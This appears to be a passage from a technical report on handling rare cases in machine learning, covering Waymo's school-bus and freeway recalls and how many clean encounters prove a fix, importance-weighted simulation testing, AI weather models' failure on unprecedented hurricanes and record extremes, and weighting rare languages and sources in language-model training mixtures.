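Waymo's published crash record is much better than human drivers'. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

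Crash records omit cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Even the injuries that such driving would eventually cause would hardly change the average risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child. At the Austin rate of 1.5 passes a week, there would be one injury in about 13 years, during which a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover 1.3 billion miles. Encounters with stopped school buses are such a small share of driving that the average risk can be low even if the risk around the buses is unacceptable.

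Waymo's 19 violations in Austin do not establish that its cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to drivers of all kinds over roughly the same period, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo's violations are about 0.3% of that number. A fair comparison would need data on how often Waymo's cars and other drivers met a stopped bus, which the citation count does not include.

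But a software defect affects every car that runs the same version, whereas a careless driver endangers only the children on one route. Waymo reported in its recall filing that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. If the fleet doubles before the company fixes the software, so does the number of dangerous encounters.

Freeway closures have caused similar trouble. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo reported that its cars had driven into construction zones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All affected cars had an update by June 29, 2026, but Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. California then banned its cars from freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall on November 19, without a software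 remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall that day concerned hand signals from police and other emergency staff, after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

### How many clean encounters prove a fix?

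Suppose a car fails to stop for a school bus with probability p, independently each time. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p·n)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when p·n is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of no failures in n encounters. So after n encounters with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

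To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700 encounters, and if two occur, it rises to about 6,300.

A fleet of 3,000 cars would have 3,000 encounters once each car had met one stopped school bus, but the test would take place next to real children, and somebody would have to check what each car did. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters is the n in the formula, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

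The same reasoning works with weeks instead of encounters, if the amount of driving near school buses stays the same. At 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without any would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, since one would expect three. Showing that it had fallen by 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take 20 weeks without a violation, and showing a 99% reduction would take 200, or more than five school years. Waymo's period without citations, excluding the summer holiday, is about 20 weeks. If the cameras caught every violation and the cars drove as much during school hours as before, this would be substantial evidence of an improvement in Austin.

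These numbers hold only if the encounters are independent and typical of those to come. Tests in a parking lot can easily fail to meet these conditions. Suppose that the software fails only with a light pattern found on one bus in 20. If a developer picks seven buses at random, there is a 70% chance that none of them has the pattern. In that case, the cars could encounter the same seven buses thousands of times without showing the fault.

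The rule also applies only while the software stays the same. Waymo's features for keeping out of the way of buses were in use before the August release, apparently without causing this error, until new predictions changed how they behaved. The clean encounters from before that release were therefore poor evidence about the software that followed. Any update that could affect behaviour around school buses in principle resets the count to zero. Developers instead repeat old tests and assume that unrelated parts of the software still work as before, but the August release shows that it can be hard to tell which parts are unrelated.

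### Testing on deliberately dangerous scenarios

Testers can run fewer tests if they make dangerous situations much more common in testing than they are on the road, then use importance weights to correct for the difference. Here the weights are for measuring a finished system, not training it.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one drive out of 1,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 2% of those drives and never in the others. Its true crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 drives. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 20% of its value would require around 25 crashes, or 1.25 million ordinary drives.

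In a simulator, the developer can make half of the drives include a dangerous cut-in. Now 25 crashes take only about 2,500 drives. The dangerous drives are 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash:

25 · (0.001 / 0.5) / 2,500 = 0.00002

This is again 1 in 50,000, with 500 times fewer drives.

Real traffic is harder to skew towards danger because danger can come from many combinations of movements by several vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car to create danger. These vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, more often than a person would. A drive's weight is the natural probability of its manoeuvres divided by their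 probability in the test. If a crash takes two unlikely manoeuvres in a row, their weights multiply.

Learning which manoeuvre to make, and when, is the hard part because most of the driving data contain almost no danger. Feng and colleagues removed the moments without danger from the training data and connected the remaining ones, so the simulated vehicles learned only from critical situations. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated traffic to what its software received. The method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing.

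Skewed testing is only this efficient if the developer knows roughly where the failures are. In the cut-in example, ordinary drives make up 99.9% of real driving but only half of the test, so each one has a weight of about 2. A single crash in an ordinary drive among the 2,500 tests would add 8 in 10,000 to the estimated crash rate, 40 times as much as the 25 crashes in dangerous situations combined. If no such crash occurred, the developer might report a rate far too low. An error in a situation that nobody considered dangerous, such as waiting behind a bus, could easily go undetected in a test of this kind.

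### When the simulated cases are unrealistic

Weighting makes the estimate correct on average for the traffic in the simulator, which may differ from traffic on the road. If dangerous cut-ins happen in one drive out of 200 instead of one in 1,000, the weights are five times too small and so is the estimated crash rate. If simulated drivers brake later than real ones, the car may crash in 2% of the simulated cut-ins but only 0.5% of real ones, and the estimate is four times too high. In both cases, running more simulations narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate.

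A simulator can also leave out the cause of a failure. The January incident in Austin depended on a remote assistant's answer. If the simulated assistant always answered correctly, the car would wait for the bus every time, and the problem would not appear however the cases were weighted. A realistic test would need simulated assistants that make mistakes about as often as real ones do, and in the same situations.

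Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, tried to make the simulated traffic itself more accurate. They used recorded traffic to train a model of how vehicles interact, then adjusted it so that dangerous events occurred about as often as in reality. The simulated traffic closely matched real data on ordinary behaviour, such as speeds and distances between vehicles, and on near misses and the rate, type and severity of crashes.

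Such a comparison is a good check when there are enough real events. It is weakest for the rarest situations, because a developer who has recorded only a handful cannot accurately measure how often they occur or tell whether the simulated versions are realistic.

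## AI weather models and the strongest hurricanes: when the rare case is missing from the data

Reweighting makes rare examples count for more, so the training data must contain at least a few. Detailed global weather records cover only several decades and may not include the strongest hurricane that could hit a region. Climate scientists call an extreme that is physically possible but has not yet been observed a "gray swan." Researchers can test how a model handles gray swans by deleting the strongest storms from its training data.

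### Training on past weather

Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. A purely learned model instead trains on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models use ERA5, the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FourCastNet, one of the first, takes 20 variables such as wind, temperature and pressure on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. For a five-day forecast, it runs 20 times, using each output as the next input.

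The loss is usually the squared or absolute error, averaged over the whole grid and all training dates. Storms make up little of that average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations.

Squared error also smooths extremes when the outcome is uncertain, because the forecast with the lowest expected error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the wind at some place is equally likely to reach 10 or 40 metres per second. A forecast of 25 has an average squared error of 225, compared with 450 for a forecast of 40. The model therefore learns to forecast 25, which is wrong in both cases.

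### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on several versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The versions were:

- The full data.
- No strong storms. The team removed every moment at which pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data. In ERA5 this corresponds roughly to storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories on the hurricane scale.
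- A control of the same size. Here the team removed moments at random but kept all the strong storms.
- No strong storms in the western Pacific, or none in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5. For each storm, each network made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version.

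Networks trained on the full data forecast the storms' development fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong storms had some success on the first day if the forecast began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, but then the strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that the storm would weaken. None of these forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

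In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster using it would have expected a Category 3 hurricane and had no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

The control did about as well as the full version, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure. The control is also a mild test of subsampling, because moments with strong storms made up about 33% of its data, compared with about 25% of the full data. The higher share brought no clear improvement.

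The problem did not show up in standard scores. The full, control and no-strong-storm versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms equally well, because a storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

### Transfer between oceans

The data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms at higher latitudes. These did not help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts, and very low pressure there often occurs with weak winds.

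Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. When the team removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one basin, the networks forecast strengthening for every test storm there, in many cases to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as with the full data. The remaining loss may simply reflect the smaller number of strong storms in the training data, since the western Pacific supplied about 51% of the cyclones removed in the global version. The North Atlantic supplied only about 9%, but the evidence there is limited because Sun and colleagues list four Atlantic test storms in *Supporting Information* (2025), the study's appendix.

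Something similar may have happened with the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The researchers who studied the case attribute the successful forecasts to similar events in other regions. Whether a case is missing therefore depends on the whole training set and the physics of the event, not just the local record.

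FourCastNet could apply what it learned from strong storms in one ocean to strong storms in another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn in the same way to behave similarly. But they tested only one model and one kind of extreme, and some other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### What no weight can do

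Weighted training depends only on the losses on training examples. Suppose two models give the same output on every training example, but for storms stronger than any in the data, one predicts further strengthening and the other holds the pressure near 980 hPa. Their weighted losses are equal whatever the weights, so no weighting can favour the right one. Oversampling and group DRO have the same limit because they, too, change only how much existing examples count.

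A large weight can compensate for a case being rare, although it reduces the effective sample size, but no weight can supply a case that is absent from the data. Weights may still change the forecast for an unseen storm indirectly, for instance by making the model fit the strongest storms in its training data more closely, but the loss doesn't measure whether that change is an improvement. Sun and colleagues say that weighted losses can help with rare events in the training set but "will not help with gray swans". The missing information has to come from new observations, simulations or physical assumptions built into the model.

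Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones. Giving those storms more weight in training would make a model better at reproducing the underestimated winds.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real record-breaking weather. They counted a record whenever a value on land was more extreme than every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

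They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had lower wind errors. GraphCast's developers had earlier found it better than HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record.

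Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models extrapolate poorly. But developers train such models to minimise the average squared or absolute error, and the resulting smoothing can reverse the ranking by itself. For example, a model's temperature forecasts might vary as much as real temperatures do, with both following normal distributions and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Multiplying every forecast's departure from the average by 0.9, the factor that minimises both kinds of error, would then reduce the root-mean-square error over all days by about 2.5%. On days when the real temperature is three standard deviations above average, it would increase that error by about 31%, even though the rescaled forecasts contain exactly the same information as the originals.

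In this example, the smoother forecasts would not be at a disadvantage if the cases were selected by what the models forecast instead of by what happened. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still did better. That is stronger evidence of a real weakness, though the test used far fewer events.

### Comparing whole ensembles

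An ensemble avoids the smoothing by producing many forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN). It also tests ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

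The score for all days was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the forecast distribution is from the outcome. The score for records was the Brier score, applied to the forecast probability of a heat record. The table gives results for 2022, with ranges across lead times of up to five days.

| Measure | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
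|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over ECMWF, all days, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement over ECMWF, heat records, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles did better on both records and ordinary days, and they forecast about the right number of records. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed just as few records, but it forecast about 39% more than occurred, so a low miss rate can come from overforecasting.

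The result depends partly on what the forecasts are checked against. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions. For the same year, the analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 was again better than the ensemble when checked against 5,778 weather stations, by 10%, and WeatherGen was better by 7%.

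Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one kind of extreme, and they do not rule out problems with extrapolation. A temperature that is a record in London has occurred many times elsewhere, so a learned model may be able to apply patterns from those places, as it did between oceans, but if a cyclone is stronger than any in the training data, there are no comparable examples from other places to use. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better, but almost all the evidence on records concerned models that produce a single forecast instead of an ensemble.

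### Weighting the loss towards extremes

Giving extremes more weight in training can help when they do occur in the data. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, describe HRRRCast, a learned weather model for the United States with a three-kilometre grid. More than 90% of its training samples show little or no heavy weather. For rain and radar reflectivity, which indicates storm intensity, they raised the loss weight smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for values between about 4 and 10 standard deviations from normal.

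In tests with a coarser version, the weights improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong storms at most lead times. Raising the maximum weight from 3 to 5 gave about the same results for rain and generally worse ones for reflectivity. Stronger weights could raise the scores for extremes while making the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic. Carpenter and colleagues chose a maximum of 3, which they say preserved performance on common weather, although some short-range rain models use weights of up to 800.

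Developers can also weight the score of a probabilistic forecast. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

integral over z of w(z) · [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]²

where 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. With w(z) = 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary CRPS. To emphasise extremes, one sets w(z) to 1 above a threshold and to 0 below it. Training then ignores how the forecast divides probability among the values below the threshold, so accuracy there can suffer.

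*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) found that training with a score that gives no weight to wind speeds below a threshold improved forecasts of extreme wind but worsened the ordinary CRPS. The ordinary CRPS worsened more with the threshold at the 90th percentile than at the 80th. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found a similar trade-off in calibration for wind speeds in the United Kingdom. A developer can limit the loss by giving ordinary values a smaller weight instead of none.

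Giving extreme weather more weight in training does not guarantee better warnings of it. *TailWeather* (2026) describes a small correction to FourCastNet's forecasts, trained with more weight on extreme weather. The correction reduced the error in wind speed by 30% to 55% at seven days, but detection of extreme events got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year. The experiment does not establish why. The correction may have pulled uncertain forecasts towards the mean, which lowers the squared error but takes some of them below the threshold for an extreme.

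### Oversampled and simulated storms

There is less evidence for oversampling. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a learned model that adds fine detail to coarse simulations. Because tropical cyclones are rare, its developers sampled patches within 30 degrees of the equator eight times as often as others. Those latitudes cover half the Earth's surface, so if sampling was otherwise even by area, their share of the training data rose from 50% to 89%. Most of the extra patches presumably contained no cyclone. The model reproduced the energy of 72 cyclones well, but the version the developers compared it with differed in several ways, so it is unknown how much oversampling helped or how much it hurt performance elsewhere.

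Simulation could in principle supply a case that is missing from the data. In rare-event sampling, for example, researchers start many simulations with a physics-based model, stop those moving away from the extreme, and continue from slightly altered copies of those approaching it. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this method with a fast learned model. Sun and colleagues suggest adding the resulting extremes to the training data.

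*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) instead altered the starting conditions of real hurricanes. It used gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to find small changes that led to a chosen outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but the altered version took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Four other hurricanes gave similar results.

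Hakim and Agrawal propose using such storms as training data, among other uses, but it is unclear how much they would improve forecasts. As with simulated driving scenarios, a model trained on unrealistic storms will learn their errors. Learned generators are a doubtful source because nobody has yet shown that they produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data. Physics-based storms follow the right equations, but researchers would still have to fit them into realistic global weather. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested, so there are no good figures yet for how much it would improve forecasts of unseen extremes or how many false alarms it would add.

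### Newer operational models

Learned ensembles now lead in predicting where cyclones go. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also had the lowest track errors of any publicly available guidance in 2026, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center. But FourCastNet predicted paths just as well when its training data contained no strong cyclones, so accurate tracks don't show that a model can forecast unprecedented strength.

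FGN and GenCast still forecast peak winds that were too weak in the 2025 test, although their developers had fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger than in ERA5. ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Chalumeau and colleagues studied only cyclones that occurred, so they could not measure false alarms.

A simple correction may remove much of this error. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) added one to a version of AIFS that badly underestimated cyclone strength. The corrected forecasts of maximum wind and central pressure were competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the system in a few hours from a small number of prompts.

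Other developers use a learned model for the large-scale weather and a physics-based model for the intensity. In one case that Messori and colleagues review, researchers ran a regional physics-based model for the July 2023 floods in northern China. It gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather, a learned model, supplied the conditions at the region's edges, but only 3 days ahead when a conventional global model did. The physics-based model can produce rainfall that no training example contains, though its own approximations still limit its accuracy.

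## Language-model training mixtures: giving rare languages and subjects more weight

A weather model trains on records of the atmosphere it will later forecast, but language models have no such natural target. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. People use the finished model to explain things, translate or write code, and hardly ever to continue random web pages. There is no reason to expect the web to cover subjects in the proportions in which people ask about them. Developers may also want the model to learn things that are scarce on the web, such as careful mathematics or Swahili.

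Filtering also changes each language's share of a web dataset. For *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) prepared a dataset covering more than 100 languages. An older version had removed pages using lists of offensive terms, some of which also appear inside harmless Chinese words. When they dropped every term that removed more than 10% of a language's pages, the Chinese part of the dataset more than doubled. They also required the language detector to be at least 95% confident instead of 70%, which removed 6% of all documents but 86% of the Welsh ones. Many of those were probably not Welsh, since an audit of the older version had found that only 40% of the documents labeled Marathi were well-formed Marathi.

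Even with accurate counts, a developer would still have to decide whether each page, each speaker or each language should count equally.

### Sampling languages by a power of their size

The usual compromise is to make a language's share of training proportional to its size raised to a power a between 0 and 1. If language l has n(l) tokens, its share is

q(l) = n(l)ᵃ / (sum of n(k)ᵃ over all languages k)

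With a = 1, languages keep their natural shares, and with a = 0, they all get equal shares. Many papers report the "temperature" instead, which is 1/a.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, so Swahili's natural share is 0.1%. If the developer samples each language in proportion to its token count raised to the power 0.3, English gets 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, times as much weight as Swahili, and Swahili's share rises to about 11%. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, that is about 56 billion tokens of Swahili. Since the developer has only 1 billion, each is repeated about 56 times.

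XLM-R, an influential multilingual model from 2020, used a power of 0.3, and several other models of that period used 0.5 or 0.7. A lower power helps languages with little text but reduces training on the others. The XLM-R paper described a "curse of multilinguality", in which languages compete for a model's limited capacity. However, the studies that compared powers used models with at most a billion parameters, and the harm from repetition turned out to grow with model size.

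### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure the value of repeated text. For up to about four passes through the same data, called epochs, repeated text was almost as useful as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 epochs, further repetition added very little.

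They summarised the results in a formula. If a model sees U different tokens once and then repeats them R times, the training is worth about as much as one pass through

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is about 15. However often the data are repeated, D′ cannot exceed 16 times U. The table applies this formula to the Swahili example.

| Power | Swahili's share | Swahili tokens in training | Epochs | Worth in fresh tokens | English tokens in training |
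|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 billion | 499.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 3.9 billion | 4 | 3.7 billion | 496 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 15 billion | 15 | 10 billion | 485 billion |
| 0.3 | 11% | 56 billion | 56 | 15.6 billion | 444 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 250 billion | 250 | 16 billion | 250 billion |

Lowering the power from 1 to 0.7 removes 3.4 billion English tokens and adds the equivalent of about 3.2 billion Swahili tokens. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 removes about 41 billion English tokens but adds the equivalent of only about 5 billion Swahili tokens.

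The formula is probably too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it allows for repeated data being useless but not harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the formula greatly underestimates the loss of models that got worse midway through training, such as some trained for 44 epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided this assumption by comparing each model directly with models of the same size trained on fresh data. If U different tokens, repeated to make D tokens in total, give the same loss as a single pass through F fresh tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

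(F − U) / (D − U)

For example, if four epochs on 1 billion tokens do as well as one epoch on 3 billion, each repeated token is worth two thirds of a fresh one. In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, each token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value fell to one half after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

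Repeating the training data left the model worse than a single pass would have in about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could compare the two. When the amount of data was fixed, larger models were more sensitive to repetition, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

Neither study trained on a mix of languages, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the Swahili example. Text in English or a related language can make up for some of the missing Swahili, but repeating text in one language may harm performance in the others. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much damage as halving the size of the model.

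### Capping repetition

UniMax, a method from Chung and colleagues, divides the training budget as evenly as possible among languages without repeating any language's data more than a set number of times. It starts with the smallest language and gives it an equal share of the budget, or as many tokens as the repetition limit allows if that is less. It then divides the rest among the remaining languages in the same way.

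Suppose the developer adds a third language, with 100 billion tokens, to the English and Swahili, and caps each language at four epochs. An equal share of the 500 billion training tokens would be 167 billion, but Swahili reaches its cap at 4 billion, so UniMax gives the third language and English 248 billion each. A power of 0.3 would give Swahili 39 billion, the third language 154 billion and English 307 billion. UniMax therefore gives the smallest language less than the power rule does and the middle one more.

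The team compared UniMax, without repeating any text, to sampling with powers of 1 and 0.3 in three sizes of model, the largest with 13 billion parameters. With a power of 0.3, the largest model clearly overfitted Yoruba, the language with the least text. Its loss on new Yoruba text began to rise as it memorised the training examples. The medium-sized model overfitted slightly, and the smallest did so only in a longer run.

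UniMax had the highest average score at all three model sizes on questions written by native speakers of nine languages. It scored higher on Swahili than a power of 0.3 did, despite using less Swahili text. English made up 47.7% of the training data with a power of 1 and about 1% under UniMax, but the English score was only about 1% higher with a power of 1.

The evidence for any particular cap on repetition is weak. In the smallest model, average scores were 82.2 without repetition, 81.5 with up to five epochs and 81.8 with up to ten. In a longer run of that model, UniMax scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 for a power of 0.3 and 81.2 for a power of 1, which keeps the natural proportions. Most of the gain came from moving away from those proportions. The cap may matter more in larger models.

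### DoReMi: finding where loss can still fall

Subjects are harder to balance than languages because a developer cannot simply aim for equal shares. Nobody knows whether a philosophy paper should count as much as a court opinion. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, choose the weights automatically, using small models to decide what a large one should train on:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
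2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, treating each source of text as a group. Instead of plain loss, use excess loss, meaning how far the proxy's loss on a source is above that of the reference model.
3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

Excess loss is a better guide than plain loss because a high plain loss may only mean that a text is unpredictable. Suppose the proxy's loss is 4.0 on near-random text and 2.5 on programming manuals, while the reference model's losses are 3.9 and 2.0. If both sources start with a weight of one half and the step size η is 1, plain loss would raise the near-random text to 82% in one step. Excess loss would instead raise the manuals to 60%, because the larger gap between the two models' losses shows that there is more to learn from them.

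Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a dataset with 22 sources of text. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose each source's weight for training a model with 8 billion, which added 8% to the computation needed for training. The larger model's average accuracy on five tasks, mostly factual questions, was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default weights. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

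| Source | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| PubMed Central papers | 10.7% | 0.5% |

DoReMi gave most of the added weight to ordinary web pages. It also raised the shares of subtitles and philosophy about tenfold, but it did not favour rare sources in general. Loss fell on all 22 sources, including those given much less weight than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable texts, and that they learn skills from the varied web pages that help with the other sources.

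It is less clear that the method finds the best mix. When the small models had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi favoured a different collection of web pages and the large model improved less. Its average loss was 1.64 with the default weights, 1.40 with weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy and 1.54 with weights from the 1-billion-parameter proxy. The larger proxy's weights helped even though the proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of its size. The dataset's makers had chosen the default weights by rules of thumb, so those weights may have been easy to improve.

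The gain also depended on the dataset. On another dataset, which had eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round, which started from the weights found in the first, performed as well as weights that other developers had tuned on the test tasks.

### Comparing many small training runs

Many newer methods train a large number of small models on different fixed mixes and predict the best mix from the results. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied how to do this while developing Olmo 3, an open language model. For each test task, they fit the formula

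predicted loss = c + e^(A·p)

where p is the list of the sources' shares, and c and the numbers in A are estimated from the small runs. They then look for the mix with the lowest average predicted loss. About three small runs per source were enough. Models with 30 million parameters ranked mixes in much the same order as models with 1 billion did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while models with 1 million parameters were much less reliable.

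The search needs a limit on repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the best predicted mix is 40% code, a run as long as the whole dataset would repeat the code eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore require each source's share to be at most

k · (tokens available from the source) / (tokens in the training run)

where k is the maximum number of epochs, for example 4. As they relaxed this limit, the share of software text rose and that of literature fell. This suggests that literature had partly been a substitute for more useful text that had run out.

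They also found that the mix with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice. Penalizing mixes far from the natural proportions improved the results, because it kept the search from picking mixes just because their loss had been predicted too low.

In a test with 64 sources and models of 1 billion parameters, the optimised mixes improved the average score on the test tasks by about 12% over natural proportions. The best mix reached the natural mix's final score in about a third of the training steps. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found flaws in how DoReMi updates its weights, but they compare versions of their own approach with one another, not with DoReMi. Olmix optimises for tasks that the developers chose, including mathematics, code and general knowledge, whereas DoReMi uses no test tasks.

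### How Olmo 3 divided its training data

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the result for a full-sized model. In the table, "average copies" is the number of tokens in the training mix divided by the number available.

| Source | Share of available text | Share of training mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
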